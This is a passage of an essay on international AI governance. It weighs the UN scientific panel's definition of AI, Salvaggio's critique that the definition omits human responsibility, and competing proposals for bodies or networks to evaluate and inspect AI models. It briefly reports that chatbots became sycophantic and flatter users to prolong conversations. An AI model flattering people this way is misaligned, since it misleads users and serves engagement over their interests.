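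Digital Watch's *Why science matters in global AI governance* reports that Bengio has defended early attention to AI by comparing it with climate change, where uncertainty about catastrophe is no reason to ignore it. The comparison supports paying attention, but it helps less with p and q, because climate scientists have long temperature records and well-tested physics.

The UN panel supports its warning about the evidence dilemma by citing the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired. The warning may well be correct, but its appearance in both documents should count as one assessment, not two independent ones.

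### Did the panel leave people out of its definition?

The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) found a different value judgement in the report's definition of AI. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, he argues that the panel, apparently trying to be neutral, described AI as if nobody had made it. The danger is that governments will copy the definition into policies and lose sight of who is accountable.

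Salvaggio compares the UN panel's definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and that people design to operate with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped the references to human-defined objectives and to design. The EU's AI Act restored only the reference to design. The UN panel mentions neither. It describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and says that what they have in common is learning "from experience represented by data".

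Salvaggio is right that the definition mentions no developers or objectives. The claim that no "human" appears is true only of the quoted lines. In the next sentence, the panel writes that models learn from "human cultural traces", such as texts, images and code. But here the panel mentions people only as the source of the data, not as those who choose it or train the model.

The claim that the report as a whole hides human responsibility is weaker. Salvaggio acknowledges that the panel identifies "design and deployment decisions" as the primary drivers of harm in one passage. The panel also writes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and it describes AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable". But it writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations, which makes flattery sound like the chatbots' own idea, even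 though companies trained them on people's approval and could have trained them differently.

The AI Act's definition of an AI system does not mention companies, but other articles define providers and deployers and give them duties. A government that used the panel's wording could also assign duties in separate provisions. Salvaggio suggests that the wording reflects Bengio's concern with AI as a threat to human survival. That is hard to establish from the text, since the OECD had dropped human-defined objectives from its own definition three years earlier.

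Still, the omission did not make the definition more neutral. People design AI systems, a fact that governments from Washington to Beijing could have accepted in the definition. Leaving it out suits anyone who would rather discuss what AI might do than its makers' decisions.

### Who should judge?

Microsoft's Brad Smith, quoted by Digital Watch, thinks people often disagree about AI because they haven't agreed on a definition of the problem, not because they have fundamental differences. If he is right, almost any competent and trusted group could do much to resolve these disagreements. The zilpaterol vote is a reason to doubt this, because Codex members agreed on the science and still split over the limits. Good judges of the evidence are still worth having, and at least four proposals address who they should be.

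The best argument for the UN is that every country already belongs to it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Those countries now receive the same assessment at the same time as the United States and China. The panel's main weakness is that it reviews existing research and has no right to inspect a model. The panel says that even government experts see mainly the test data that developers choose to share. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the American government rejects the panel.

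China has sponsored an alternative. On 16 July 2026, ten days after the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports that the organisation aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair (*Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). According to RCC, a regional communications body based in Russia, the organisation's main functions include harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source AI.

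The organisation's strongest claim is that it offers developing countries better access to AI and a share in writing rules that American companies or European regulators would otherwise set for them. Guterres attended the signing and told the Shanghai conference that every nation needed a seat at the table. But China, one of the two leading AI powers, proposed the organisation and hosts it, and neither the United States nor any EU member has joined. China's standard treats harm to the national image as a safety risk, and governments outside the organisation will have no vote on whether such items enter its harmonised standards.

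The Call for Control asked governments to explore a new oversight body. If it had the power to verify compliance, this body could, unlike the other two, examine unreleased models instead of relying on what companies publish. Aviation and nuclear inspectors have shown that such access can work. Its main weakness is that it would need the consent of the countries where the developers are, and neither the United States nor China has signed the Call. It would also set standards as well as check them, so its inspectors might end up defending their own organisation's limits, much as JECFA's members did in the hormone case.

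Konstantinos Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, would rather spread the expertise among many connected institutions. The model is the internet, where one organisation develops technical standards, others allocate addresses, and none runs all of it. Internet security developed in a similar way. After a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, countries and companies formed their own response teams, and from 1990 a forum helped them share what they learned. For AI, Komaitis wants national and regional institutes that use comparable methods, are accredited to handle sensitive systems and have controlled access to models. The existing Network of national institutes would be a start.

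This proposal protects best against mistakes, because an institute in Nairobi may notice a danger in a local language or public service that evaluators in California would miss, and several institutes can check one another. It also lets each country judge a system against its own laws and needs. But AI is much more concentrated than the internet, a difficulty Komaitis partly concedes. Network operators adopted common standards because they could not connect without them, whereas an AI company loses little by refusing to admit an evaluator from Kenya. The institutes would need laws that give them access, and the governments best placed to pass such laws are again those of the United States and China.

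The UN panel could review such institutes' findings, which would give it better evidence than published papers and let countries without an institute use the results. Much would then depend on whether the institutes also had to share unfavourable results. Britain and Canada already plan to keep their sensitive reports within an intelligence alliance, and a UN panel with Chinese and Russian members is unlikely to see them.
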